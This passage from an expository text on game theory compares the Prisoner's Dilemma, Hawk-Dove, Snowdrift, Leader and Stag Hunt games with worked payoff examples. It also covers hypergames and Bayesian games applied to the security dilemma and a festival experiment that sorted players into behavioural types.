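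The type of game also depends on what chances a loser still has. In the simulation, winning scored 60, serious injury scored −100, and retreating unhurt scored 0, because the animal could try again for another mate. Maynard Smith and Price note that if retreating were as bad as injury, all-out fighting would be the best strategy. This would apply to a species in which each male fights once in his life and everything depends on the result. Lowering S far enough therefore turns the game back into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

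### Clearing a snowdrift

The snowdrift story leads to the same game without any fighting. In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner’s Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005), two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the road takes effort c, which they split if both shovel. A driver who sits in the car while the other shovels gets b, so T = b. The other payoffs are R = b − c/2, S = b − c and P = 0.

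With b = 3 and c = 2, the payoffs T, R, S and P are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is the Hawk-Dove order. Since S exceeds P, a driver would rather shovel alone than spend the night in the snow. The share of cooperators at equilibrium is 1 − c/(2b − c), or one half. Drivers then average 1.5, compared with 2 if everyone shovelled.

If the snow is deeper and clearing it costs 4, T is still 3 and P is still 0, but R falls to 1 and S to −1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The same happens whenever c is between b and 2b, because the job is then worth doing together but not alone. If c is above 2b, the job isn't worth doing at all, and the game is Deadlock.

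Mistaking one game for the other can lead to bad advice. In simulations where players on a grid deal only with their neighbours, cooperators in a Prisoner's Dilemma can survive by forming compact clusters. In the snowdrift game, players do better by doing the opposite of their neighbours, so cooperators form thin branches surrounded by defectors. Doebeli and Hauert report that, unless cooperation requires little sacrifice, snowdrift players on a grid cooperate less than those in a population where everyone mixes. Keeping people in small local groups might therefore help cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma but reduce it in a snowdrift game.

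The drivers may also be able to choose how hard they work. Doebeli and Hauert describe models in which effort varies continuously and each individual benefits from its own contribution. A population that starts with moderate effort can split into some individuals who do a great deal and others who do almost nothing. Doebeli and Hauert call this split the "Tragedy of the Commune".

### Threats and commitment

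A player in Hawk-Dove can gain by making itself unable to give way. The standard example is a driver in Chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. In the contest with V = 4 and C = 8, an animal facing a rival that is certain to fight gets 0 by retreating and −2 by fighting, so it retreats and the rival gets 4. If C is only 2, the contest is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Fighting back then brings 1 instead of 0, so the animal fights whether or not its rival is committed, and the rival gains nothing by committing.

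The threat doesn't have to be certain, because an animal does better to give way whenever it thinks the chance of a fight is above V/C. That threshold is one half when the harm from an injury, C, is 8 and one in twenty when it is 80. The worse the clash would be, the smaller the risk needed to make a player back down. Brinkmanship relies on this, and both sides can use it. If both commit before learning what the other has done, they clash, though each was trying to make the other give way. Each therefore wants to commit first, which only moves the problem of who gives way to an earlier stage.

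Commitments also invite bluffing. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that animals could gain by appearing to be in an uncontrollable rage, since others would avoid them. But if most of the rage were faked, selection would favour individuals who called the bluff. A sign that nobody can fake works better. They give musth as a possible example, a periodic state in male elephants in which dark fluid from the temporal glands runs down the face. Other elephants keep away from a male in musth, and he may keep a higher rank for a while after it ends. In the models of Winter and colleagues, an unfakeable emotion helped players cooperate, whereas here it helps one player get more than the other.

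### Letting the owner keep it

Players can avoid clashes without threats if they both notice a difference between them and use it to settle who gives way. Suppose one animal found the prize and the other came later, and all animals follow the rule "fight if you are the owner, retreat if you are the latecomer". With V = 4 and C = 8, an animal that is equally often owner and latecomer gets 4 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 2, which is double what it would get in the mixture of hawks and doves.

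An individual that always fights would get 4 as an owner and −2 as a latecomer, for an average of 1. One that always plays dove would also average 1, getting 2 as an owner, because it shares with a latecomer that also displays, and 0 as a latecomer. Both averages are below the 2 from following the ownership rule, so the rule is stable. The rule can't settle a single Prisoner's Dilemma, which is what the game becomes if C is 2, because a latecomer would then get 1 by fighting an owner and 0 by yielding.

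The same arithmetic also supports the opposite rule, in which the owner always leaves. Maynard Smith and Parker show that both rules are stable if ownership doesn't affect the value of the prize or the chance of winning. In practice it usually does. An owner may have built a nest or learned the territory, and so have more to lose. Even then, the opposite rule can sometimes be stable once every animal follows it, but a population that began by ignoring ownership would evolve towards letting the animal with more at stake keep the prize.

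Size can also determine who retreats. Funnel-web spiders fighting over a web vibrate it, which reveals their weights, and the lighter spider retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser can make it the winner.

A convention also prevents waste when nobody can get hurt and the prize goes to whoever holds out longer. Maynard Smith and Price found that the stable strategy in such a "war of attrition" is to wait for a random time, with the amount each side is willing to spend averaging V, the value of the prize. The contest ends when the less patient side gives up, and by then each side has spent V/2 on average. Together they have spent as much as the prize is worth, whereas they would spend nothing under a rule that the owner keeps it.

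A coin toss that both players can see would settle the contest as well as ownership does. In the contest over V, it gives each player an average of V/2, the same as mutual cooperation, because there is only one prize to divide. In the snowdrift game, a coin toss also matches mutual cooperation on average, because clearing the road takes the same total work, c, however the drivers share it. T + S therefore equals 2R in both games.

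When mutual cooperation is worth more than that, a coin toss is a poor solution. Suppose T = 7, R = 6, S = 2 and P = 0. Players average 4.5 with a coin toss and about 4.67 if they randomise at the mixed equilibrium. They can do better with a mediator who draws one of three equally likely cards, marked "both cooperate", "only Ann defects" and "only Ben defects", and privately tells each player their own part. If Ann is told to cooperate, there is an even chance that Ben was too, so she expects 4 by obeying and 3.5 by defecting. If she is told to defect, she knows Ben will cooperate, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by cooperating. The same is true for Ben, so both have reason to obey, and each averages 5. This is called a correlated equilibrium, an idea introduced by Robert Aumann. No mediator could do the same in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player would ignore any instruction to cooperate.

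### Who crosses first

Leader applies when both players do worse if they both cooperate than if only one of them does. For example, two drivers arrive at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. Each can wait, which counts as cooperating, or drive on. If one drives on and the other waits, the one who waits loses a minute. If both wait, each loses three minutes before one of them gives up waiting. If both drive on, they meet in the middle and lose ten minutes backing up.

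| Minutes lost, as payoffs | Wait | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | −3, −3 | −1, 0 |
| **Drive on** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

T is 0, S is −1, R is −3 and P is −10, so the game is Leader. At the mixed equilibrium, each driver waits with probability three-quarters and loses 2.5 minutes on average.

In Leader, mutual cooperation is no longer the aim. A driver who always lets the other go first loses one minute per meeting, which is better than waiting together or randomising. Both players should therefore welcome a rule that lets the same side go first every time, although each would prefer to be on that side. In Hawk-Dove, a player who always gives way does worse than under mutual cooperation, and so has a reason to complain.

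A snowdrift game can also become a Leader game. If two drivers shovelling together get in each other's way, so that each loses 2.5 instead of 1, R falls from 2 to 0.5, which is less than the 1 a driver gets by shovelling alone. The drivers should then agree on who will shovel rather than urge each other to help.

Letting one player move first, in full view of the other, has different effects in different games. With the ranks 4 to 1 as payoffs, the results are:

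| Game | First player | Second player | Payoffs (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | defects | defects | 2, 2 |
| Stag Hunt | cooperates | cooperates | 4, 4 |
| Hawk-Dove | defects | cooperates | 4, 2 |
| Leader | defects | cooperates | 4, 3 |

Letting one player move first does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, it leads both players to cooperate. In Hawk-Dove, it prevents a clash, but the second player would have preferred mutual cooperation, which is worth 3 to each. In Leader, mutual cooperation is worth only 2 to each, so both players gain when one of them leads.

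If the drivers meet often, they can take turns and lose half a minute each on average. They may not even need to talk. For example, they could choose at random until one waits and the other drives on, then swap roles at every later meeting. Browning and Colman (2004), in *Evolution of coordinated alternating reciprocity in repeated dyadic games*, simulated the evolution of strategies for several repeated games. In Leader, nearly the whole population came to carry genes for taking turns. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove produced mutual cooperation instead. (Human players in the laboratory managed less well in Leader than in Hero, as Guyer and Rapoport (1969) found in *Information effects in two mixed‐motive games*.)

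### Taking turns in a Prisoner's Dilemma

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma resembles Leader if T + S is greater than 2R, a case that many definitions exclude. Neill names this case in *Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma* and gives an example in which two firms decide each season whether to launch a new version of a product. A launch costs 2. A firm that launches alone takes the whole market, worth 9, and its rival earns nothing. If both launch or neither does, each gets a share worth 3. If holding back counts as cooperation, T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

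Firms that never launch earn 3 a season, and firms that take turns average 3.5. Suppose a firm that breaks either arrangement faces a rival that launches every season from then on, and let d be the probability of another season. A firm whose turn it is to hold back gets 0 now and 7 next season, instead of 1 in both. It should keep its side of the deal if S + dT is at least P + dP, or

d ≥ (P − S) / (T − P).

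This is only 1/6. For the firms to hold back every season, d must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 2/3. Turn-taking is easier to sustain because the firm that launches already gets its highest payoff, T, and the firm that waits gives up only P − S.

The firm that waits first may still prefer holding back every season. Over two seasons it gets S + dT by taking turns and R + dR by steady cooperation. Taking turns is better for it only if

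d > (R − S) / (T − R),

which is 3/4 here. This threshold is the same as the one at which altruism turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into Leader. An altruist gives weight to the other player's T, while a player who takes turns expects to receive T himself in the next round.

With d = 0.9, the choice of who launches first is itself a Leader game. Over the first two seasons, the firm that leads expects 7 and the one that follows expects 6.3. If both hold back throughout, each expects 5.7, and if both launch throughout, each expects 1.9. Neill points out that antitrust law may stop the firms from agreeing on an order, and that a single mistake can disrupt their coordination.

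In another of Neill's examples, taking a turn is a burden. Young male dwarf mongooses take turns watching for predators, which protects the group but puts the guard at risk. A second guard at the same post would add little, so it makes sense for one to stand guard while the others stay safe.

*Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation* (Stark, 2010) finds the same problem in some Deadlock games. With T = 8, P = 3, R = 2 and S = 1, players who repeat the game each get 3 a round by always defecting but can average 4.5 by taking turns defecting while the other cooperates. Deadlock is trivial, as Rapoport called it, only for a single play or when T + S is less than 2P.

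### When the payoffs evolve

Akçay and Roughgarden (2011), in *The Evolution of Payoff Matrices*, asked whether a population in a Prisoner's Dilemma could resist mutants that change the players' payoffs. They found that mutants that gave their partners incentives to cooperate could invade, and that the resulting game was similar to Hawk-Dove.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a mutant appears that pays 1.5 to any partner who cooperates. An ordinary partner now gets 1.5 by cooperating with the mutant and only 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The mutant defects and keeps 3.5 of its 5. Both get more than the 1 that ordinary individuals get with each other, and the mutant gains more than its partner, so its type spreads. When two mutants meet, the payoffs are T = 3.5, R = 3, S = 1.5 and P = 1,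 which makes the game Hawk-Dove.

The incentive works only if the partner can respond to it. *Providing incentives to cooperate can turn swords into plowshares*, a summary from NIMBioS, the institute where Akçay worked, explains that the animals in the model recognise their payoffs and can react to incentives. Akçay and Roughgarden also found that selection often preserves several payoff types in the same population. Its members may then be playing different games, so a biologist who assigned one matrix to the whole species would be wrong about many encounters.

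The model by Király and colleagues, in which two predators hunt together, traces a longer path. Chasing the herd counts as cooperation. It costs twice as much as stalking but improves the partner's chance of a kill. The size of the prey grows with the cube of the predator's size, while appetite grows only in proportion to it. Their formulas give these payoffs:

| Predator size | T | R | P | S | Game |
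|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 | Hawk-Dove |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.51 | Harmony |

Up to size 1, a predator eats everything it kills. Above that, it leaves some meat for a partner that has failed, which makes it less risky to chase while the other stalks, so S rises above P and the game becomes Hawk-Dove. At size 1.2, about 61 percent of the predators' choices are to chase. Once they reach size √2 (about 1.41), one kill can feed both, and stalking no longer has an advantage over chasing when the partner chases. Predators that start above a size of about 0.58 evolve to be larger and go through all these stages, but those that start smaller shrink.

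The step to Harmony depends on the exact success rates that Király and colleagues chose. From √2 upwards, those rates make T and R equal, so a predator with a chasing partner does equally well by chasing or stalking. Chasing is the better strategy only because it does better when the partner stalks. If stalkers with a chasing partner succeeded 43 percent of the time instead of 42.5 percent, T would stay above R and the game would remain Hawk-Dove however large the predators grew. Király and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't always end in Harmony. The change from a Prisoner's Dilemma to Hawk-Dove is less sensitive, because it needs only enough leftovers to make chasing worthwhile when the partner stalks.

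### Telling the games apart in the field

One objection is that nobody measures payoffs in nature well enough to tell these games apart. If a prize is worth 4 and an injury reduces the payoff by somewhere between 2 and 8, the contest could be a Prisoner's Dilemma or Hawk-Dove. *Helping in humans and other animals* (2017) lists estimating payoffs and their effects on fitness among the main difficulties in identifying many-player games in species other than humans. For instance, when a group kills one large animal, each hunter's payoff depends crucially on how they share the meat, which may reflect rank, sex or ownership.

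Telling the games apart requires only the order of a few payoffs, which a researcher can sometimes find without measuring the payoffs themselves. If a few cooperators increase in number among defectors, S is above P. If a few defectors increase in number among cooperators, T is above R. When both happen, the game is Hawk-Dove, Leader or Hero. It is Hawk-Dove if cooperators reproduce faster among other cooperators than among defectors, and Leader or Hero if they reproduce faster among defectors.

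Microbes are well suited to such tests because they breed quickly. Doebeli and Hauert describe work by Turner and Chao on viruses that infect the same bacterial cell and share the products they need to reproduce. Turner and Chao showed that the viruses were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and later suggested that the interaction had evolved into a snowdrift game, in which cooperators and cheaters coexist. Greig and Travisano engineered a similar situation in yeast, where some cells make an enzyme that digests sugar outside the cell and others use the digested sugar without making the enzyme.

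Coexistence alone doesn't prove that each encounter is Hawk-Dove. Taylor and Nowak's calculations showed that siblings in a Prisoner's Dilemma can evolve as if they were playing Hawk-Dove, because they share genes. An experimenter can reduce this problem by mixing the population thoroughly, so that relatives meet no more often than by chance.

Nobody can run such tests on a crisis between states, so the case for Hawk-Dove depends on how much worse mutual defection is than giving way. For nuclear war, the gap is so large that rough estimates are enough. In a trade war, a government might well prefer tariffs on both sides to removing only its own. That would make the conflict a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a threat to keep its tariffs would not make the other side give way.

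## The view that the game is the one each player believes in

A government in a trade war can't observe the other side's payoffs, so it acts on its own idea of the conflict, which may differ from the other government's. The economist David Kreps wrote in 1990 that people who face a choice build a model of it, "typically a simplification or a misspecification" of the true situation, and then do what is best within that model. Devetag and Warglien (2008), in *Playing the wrong game*, quote his remark and add that researchers had hardly explored how people simplify.

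If Kreps is right, the true payoffs aren't enough to explain what someone does. A theorist also needs to know the player's subjective game, meaning the moves and payoffs she believes in, and what she thinks the other player believes. Two players in a Stag Hunt may therefore act exactly like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Arming out of fear

Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) begins with a Stag Hunt between states. Each state ranks mutual disarmament first, being armed while the others are not second, an arms race third, and being the only one disarmed last. Unlike Rousseau's hunters, states also face the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. For example, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any country with a coast or colonies had reason to fear that navy.

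Jervis argues that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. That feeling depends partly on how much they would give up for extra security and partly on how likely they think the other side is to cooperate. After the First World War, France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did, was willing to give up more for security, and kept a larger army.

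Leaders can also be wrong about how others see them. Suppose a state arms only to defend itself and assumes that its rival knows this. If the rival objects, the state concludes that the rival is planning an attack, because it thinks only an aggressor would have a reason to object. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, who told the Senate in 1949 that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". But a Soviet government that was only afraid of being attacked would have objected too.

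Sometimes a player leaves out an outcome. In a British army memo of 1903, W. G. Nicholson compared three possibilities for railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds one, Russia builds one, or both do. He favoured building. As Jervis points out, he never mentioned mutual cooperation, in which neither would build. He did say that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off, so R was above P. Whether Britain was in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt depended on whether it would rather build alone than have no railways at all, which he didn't consider.

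### One matrix for each player

P. G. Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977 to model conflicts in which the players see different games. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, describe the basic version, in which the theorist writes a separate game for each player. Suppose Ann and Ben both have the payoffs of a Stag Hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, but each believes that the other has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Ann's subjective game is then:

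| Ann's subjective game (Ann, Ben) | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

She has her own payoffs right and his wrong. Ben's subjective game is the mirror image of hers.

The next step is to specify what each player thinks the other's matrix looks like. In a "first-level" hypergame, neither player realises that their matrices differ, so Ann assumes that Ben sees the same matrix she does.

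In Ann's table, defecting is dominant for Ben, so she expects him to defect. Her best reply is to defect too, which gives her 2 instead of 1. Ben reasons the same way about her. Both defect and get 2 each, although mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the game they are really in and would give each of them 4.

The players won't discover their mistake from the result, because each expected the other to defect and was right. Sasaki and Kijima, in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, call an outcome stable if it is an equilibrium in every player's subjective game, since nobody is then surprised. In one of their examples, the true payoffs are those of the same Stag Hunt, but only the first player thinks that the other will defect whatever happens. The second player sees both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as equilibria, but the first player's error is enough to make mutual defection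 the only stable outcome.

Other errors come to light when one player makes a move the other didn't expect. *Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) describes a case in which one player believes that both are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while the other believes that both are in Chicken. The first player defects. If the second expects this and gives way, the first is surprised that the second cooperated. If the second defects in the hope that the first will give way, the second is surprised. If each is right about their own payoffs, they are in Called Bluff, a game in which one player has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and the other has Chicken payoffs.

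In a second-level hypergame, at least one player realises that the other may see a different game. Suppose Ann and Ben both have Stag Hunt payoffs, so both want mutual cooperation most. Ann learns this, but she also learns that Ben still thinks she has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. She should defect anyway, because he expects her to defect and so will defect himself. Knowing his payoffs doesn't help her until she can also convince him of hers. Theorists can add further levels, such as what Ben thinks Ann thinks he believes, but Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at the third because people seldom reason further.

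### How much doubt cooperation can survive

Ann may be unsure about Ben's payoffs rather than mistaken about them. The usual way to model this is a Bayesian game, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (Harsanyi, 1967). Each player may be one of several "types" with different payoffs and beliefs, and the other players assign a probability to each type.

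Suppose Ann and Ben both have Stag Hunt payoffs, and each thinks there is a probability q that the other has a Prisoner's Dilemma player's payoffs and will defect. To give cooperation its best chance, suppose they also expect every Stag Hunt player to cooperate. Ann's expected payoffs are:

- for cooperating, 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q
- for defecting, 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q

Cooperating is at least as good only if q is at most 1/2. For other Stag Hunts, the condition is

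q ≤ (R − T) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

In the earlier Stag Hunt where a hunter had to be three-quarters sure of the other, the limit is only 1/4.

Even when q is below the limit, Ann may have reason to defect. If she thinks that only a share k of Stag Hunt players will cooperate, her chance of meeting a cooperator is (1 − q)k. With the original payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile for her only if this chance is at least one half. If q is 0.3, k must be at least about 71 percent.

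Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, model the security dilemma this way. "Normal" states have Stag Hunt payoffs, and "bad" states always act aggressively. In their model, mistrust is the probability that the other state is bad.

They also consider what happens if one state moves first. If the second state sees the first move clearly, and a normal one would match it, the first has reason to cooperate even when q is as high as 2/3, because it can no longer exploit a peaceful rival by being aggressive. If the second state mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one 10 percent of the time, the limit on q falls to 63 percent. If it does so more than a third of the time, the limit is below the 1/2 that applies when both states move at once.

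Sasaki and Kijima prove that any basic hypergame can be rewritten as a Bayesian game. In our example, Ann becomes a type who is certain that Ben has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. So theorists can use Bayesian games to explain any choice they can explain with hypergames.

The difference between certainty and doubt matters more when players can learn. Suppose Ann starts with q = 0.9, and Ben makes a concession that lowers his own payoff and that a Stag Hunt player is four times as likely to make as a Prisoner's Dilemma player. Her q falls to 0.69, and after a second such concession it is 0.36, low enough for her to cooperate if she expects Stag Hunt players to do so. If she had started with q = 1, Bayes's rule would have kept it there however many concessions he made. The concessions have to lower his payoff because a player planning to exploit her would also make ones that didn't.

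### What a defection reveals

Ann can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose Ben has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, but Ann thinks he has Stag Hunt payoffs, as she does, and will cooperate. She cooperates, he defects, and she gets 1 while he gets 4. Jervis thinks that Britain made this mistake with Hitler. The British were inclined to believe that he had only limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was satisfied with the status quo.

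Seeing Ben defect doesn't tell Ann whether he wanted to exploit her or was afraid of her:

| Ann | Ben's payoffs | Ben | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| defects out of fear | Stag Hunt | defects out of fear | 2 | 2 |
| defects out of fear | Prisoner's Dilemma | defects | 2 | 2 |
| cooperates | Stag Hunt | defects out of fear | 1 | 3 |
| cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma | defects | 1 | 4 |

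Ann sees the same response and gets the same payoff from both kinds of opponent, whichever move she makes. But she should treat them differently, because reassurance might persuade a frightened Ben to cooperate next time, while the other Ben would take advantage of it.

How much she should learn from his defection depends on how often she expects Stag Hunt players to defect. Suppose her q is 0.2. If she thinks all Stag Hunt players cooperate, a single defection proves that Ben isn't one. If she thinks half of them are frightened enough to defect, her q should rise only to 1/3. If she thinks all of them would defect out of fear, it should stay at 0.2. A player who underestimates how frightened others are will therefore see too much hostility in their defections.

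Misread moves make this worse. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is bad, expects normal states to open peacefully, and knows that it misreads 10 percent of peaceful moves as hostile. If it sees what looks like a hostile opening, it should raise its estimate that the rival is bad to 71 percent. With the payoffs above, it should respond aggressively, even if the rival's move was actually peaceful.

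Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the long-run result depends on whether both sides know when one has misread a move. They assume that states meet repeatedly but care only about the current round, and that there is enough trust at the start for the first mover to try peace. If both sides know about the misreading, two normal states eventually make peace. If only the side that misread the move knows what it saw, they may end up in permanent conflict, even when misreadings are rare. The other state doesn't know that its peaceful move looked hostile, so it mistakes the response for unprovoked aggression. If states remember only the last encounter, the conflict comes and goes, because after enough rounds an accident is a likely enough explanation for the conflict that trying peace again makes sense.

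In *The arms race as a hypergame* (1982), Bennett and Dando considered the possibility that genuine fear was the main motive on both sides of the Cold War arms race. They argued that many bad decisions come from asking the wrong question rather than from incompetent analysis.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that neither the Prisoner's Dilemma nor the Stag Hunt is usually an adequate model of the security dilemma. Jervis himself points out that a state that is content today may get new leaders or new ambitions, so even a government that knew its rival's present payoffs exactly would have some reason to arm.

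### Moves that a player hasn't thought of

A player may also be unaware that a move exists. Trencsenyi and colleagues give the example of a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know about scissors. To that player, paper is the dominant move because it beats rock and ties with paper. The player chooses it confidently and is surprised to lose to scissors. Bennett and Dando used a hypergame of this kind to analyse the fall of France in 1940.

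The same can happen in the optional Prisoner's Dilemma, where players can also stay out. Suppose T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 1, staying out gives both players 2.5, and only Ben knows this option exists. Ann defects because defection is dominant in the game she sees. Ben expects this and stays out, getting 2.5 instead of 2. Ann also gets 2.5, an outcome that wasn't in her matrix.

Harsanyi's approach, as Sasaki and Kijima explain it, is to include the missing move in Ann's game but give it such a low payoff that she is sure nobody will use it. This predicts the same choice as leaving the move out. But thinking a move is foolish is different from never having thought of it, and theorists have developed games with unawareness to model players who haven't. If it hasn't occurred to Ann that Ben could stay out, she can't give that even a small probability, ask him about it or plan for it. Ben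 can change her subjective game just by mentioning it.

### The fog of conflict and the fog of cooperation

Sometimes the players agree about the situation but describe it too crudely. *What situation is this?* (Gibbons, LiCalzi and Warglien, 2017) starts from the idea that a Prisoner's Dilemma can be a mixture of two simpler games. In the first, the players' interests coincide, and they get 10 each if both cooperate, 6 each if only one does, and 2 each if neither does. In the second, their interests are opposed. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 6 and the cooperator loses 6, and otherwise both get 0. If the players must choose before they know which game it is, and the two are equally likely, their expected payoffs are T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the probability of the first game is above 3/5, cooperation is dominant.

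The published model, in *What Situation Is This?* (Gibbons, LiCalzi and Warglien, 2021), covers a range of mixtures. Each mixture has two features, the weight of the common-interest part and the reward for cooperating in it, both measured from 0 to 1. Cooperation is dominant if the two add up to more than 1, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if they add up to less. All combinations are equally likely. Players who could tell every game apart would get an average payoff of 1/6, while players who always cooperated would get 1/4.

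The players in the model, however, notice only whether each feature is high or low, meaning above or below some threshold. They treat all the games in a category alike and play what is best on average. They cooperate when both features are high and defect when both are low. When one is high and the other low, they cooperate if the two thresholds add up to more than 1, and defect if they add up to less. If both features have the same threshold, the results are:

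| Threshold | One high, one low | Average payoff | Compared with 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | defect | 0.21 | fog of cooperation |
| 0.45 | defect | 0.07 | fog of conflict |
| 0.55 | cooperate | 0.20 | fog of cooperation |
| 0.8 | cooperate | 0.05 | fog of conflict |

With a threshold of 0.2, most games count as high on both features, including many Prisoner's Dilemmas. In this "fog of cooperation", the players cooperate in all of these games because cooperation is best for the category as a whole. If they could recognise the Prisoner's Dilemmas, they would defect in them and both be worse off. With a threshold of 0.8, almost two-thirds of games count as low on both features. In this "fog of conflict", the players defect in all of these games, including many in which cooperation is actually dominant.

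Repeating the game can reverse which description is better. Suppose that anyone who defects unexpectedly loses the other's cooperation in every later situation that looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players with a threshold of 0.45 can then sustain cooperation in every game if the chance of another round is at least 75 percent, while players with a threshold of 0.55 need at least 91 percent. The first pair see Prisoner's Dilemmas in three of the four categories, so they have more cooperation to lose. At 80 percent, they do better than the second pair, although they do much worse in a single play.

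Gibbons and colleagues use the model to explain why organisations find it hard to copy more successful ones. Visitors from a firm with a threshold of 0.45 would see people at a firm with a threshold of 0.55 cooperating in games the visitors regard as Prisoner's Dilemmas, and they wouldn't understand why. The exact numbers depend on all the games being equally common. The model also assumes that players attribute unexpected payoffs to chance. People who kept good records might notice that some of their "conflicts" go better than others, and divide the category.

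### Can any behaviour be made to fit?

The main objection to explaining behaviour by subjective games is that they can be made to fit whatever the players do. If Ann defects in a Stag Hunt, the theorist can say that she thought Ben was in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if she cooperates, that she trusted him. Theorists could already choose the payoffs after the event, and subjective games let them choose the beliefs, and the beliefs about beliefs, as well.

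Fixing Ann's own payoffs removes some of this freedom. If she knows she has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, no belief about Ben's payoffs makes cooperating the better move in a single play. To explain why she cooperates, the theorist has to say that she is wrong about her own payoffs or the available moves, or that she isn't choosing in the usual way (she might be asking what the two of them should do as a team). But if she has the payoffs of a Stag Hunt or Hawk-Dove, each move is the better one under some belief about Ben.

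To test the explanation, a researcher has to find out what Ann believes without inferring it from the choice in question. Suppose she says in advance that there is a 40 percent chance that Ben will cooperate. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the Stag Hunt, cooperating is her better choice only if that chance is above 50 percent, so the theory predicts that she will defect. If the researcher raises R from 4 to 6, the threshold falls to 25 percent, and the theory predicts that she will cooperate if her estimate is still 40 percent.

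Her estimate doesn't show why she doubts Ben. The researcher can also ask her how she thinks he ranks the four outcomes, which helps to show whether she believes he is in a Prisoner's Dilemma or believes he is afraid. Devetag and Warglien measured people's understanding of games separately from their play, and found that those who misunderstood a game played in a way that fitted their misunderstanding.

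Asking players about their beliefs can also mislead, because they may not know the reasons for their expectations, and a question about the other player's ranking may prompt them to think about it for the first time. Nobody can question the governments of 1914, so historians have to rely on what leaders wrote and said. Nicholson's memo, written for colleagues, is probably a better guide to his beliefs than Acheson's testimony is to Acheson's, since Acheson knew that Moscow would be listening.

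## Whether people cooperate more when the payoffs define a different game

Skyrms points out, as do Helbing and Lozano, that a group that moves from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt can go on defecting. Experiments can measure how many people do so, because a researcher can set T, R, P and S and count who cooperates. But the researcher sets only the given payoffs, so someone who cooperates in an experimental Prisoner's Dilemma may have the effective payoffs of another game.

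### The same people in four games

In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) had 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona each play 13 to 18 rounds on a tablet. Each round had a new anonymous partner and a new payoff table. R was always 10 and P always 5, while T ranged from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10. The two moves were labelled only by colour. Players exchanged their points for tickets in a lottery for four 50-euro vouchers.

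In payoff tables that weren't on the border between two games, people cooperated 29 percent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 40 percent in Hawk-Dove, 46 percent in the Stag Hunt and 80 percent in Harmony. Compared with the Prisoner's Dilemma, putting R above T (Stag Hunt) added 17 points and putting S above P (Hawk-Dove) added 11. Doing both (Harmony) added 51, far more than the 28 points from the two separate effects combined.

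The behavioural types help explain this. The researchers gave an algorithm each person's cooperation rate in the four games, and it found five groups without any theory of what the groups should be. The last two rows of the table compare how much people would cooperate if everyone strictly followed their group's rule with how much they actually did.

| Group | Share | Cooperates when | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Hawk-Dove | Harmony |
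|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | S is at least T | no | no | no | in 19 of 25 tables |
| Pessimist | 21% | S > P | no | no | yes | yes |
| Optimist | 20% | R > T | no | yes | no | yes |
| Trustful | 17% | nearly always | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Undefined | 12% | at random | half the time | half the time | half the time | half the time |
| Total from the rules | | | 23% | 43% | 44% | 87% |
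| Actual cooperation | | | 29% | 46% | 40% | 80% |

Optimists choose the move with the best possible result, so they cooperate when a Prisoner's Dilemma is turned into a Stag Hunt. Pessimists avoid the move with the worst possible result, so they cooperate when it is turned into Hawk-Dove. The envious, nearly a third of these people, don't respond to either change. They behave as if maximising the difference between their own payoff and the other's, which is one of Kelley and Thibaut's rules, and T exceeds S in all three games.

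Each person made only about three choices with payoffs well inside each game, so any one person's group label is uncertain. The groups themselves are more reliable, since the algorithm still found five groups when the researchers left out up to 55 percent of the players.

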